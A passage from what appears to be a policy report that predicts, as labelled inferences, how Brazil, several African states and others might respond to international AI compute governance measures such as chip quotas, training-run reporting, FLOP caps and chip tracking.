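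Inspection would also burden the poorer members. A ministry that can't staff its own data centre would have to keep a register of chips and escort foreign inspectors. Regional inspectors could share the work, much as Brazil and Argentina have checked each other's nuclear sites through a joint agency since 1991. But Brazil has declined the International Atomic Energy Agency's stricter inspection protocol, and it might be just as protective of a national supercomputer.

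### Expected responses

Every prediction in this table is an inference. None is a position that a government has announced.

| Kind of regime | Expected response (inference) | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| National quotas or licences for chip imports | Brazil and other large buyers object and ask for exemptions; countries with small orders say little | Brazil accepts the November 2026 rule without seeking changes, or small buyers protest together |
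| Reporting of training runs above 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP | Most accept, because few of their projects come close | Several governments refuse even after seeing that their own projects are exempt |
| An institution that convenes states at capability thresholds | Kenya and South Africa support it, Argentina opposes it, and most others ask for money or a seat | Kenya or South Africa withdraws, or Brazil and Nigeria sign with no offer of access |
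| A worldwide cap of 10²⁴ FLOP with nothing in return | Brazil leads the resistance; countries without large machines pay little attention until inspections come up | Brazil endorses the cap and keeps its plan for Macaíba |
| The same cap, with paid-for computing time, a vote and verified limits on the United States and China | Many African governments accept; Brazil and Mexico bargain for higher limits on public machines | African governments reject an offer that donors have already funded, or Brazil signs at once |
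| Registration and tracking of chips | Most accept if suppliers pay and old chips are exempt; Brazil rejects remote shutdown | Governments refuse a free register, or Brazil buys chips that a foreign body can switch off |
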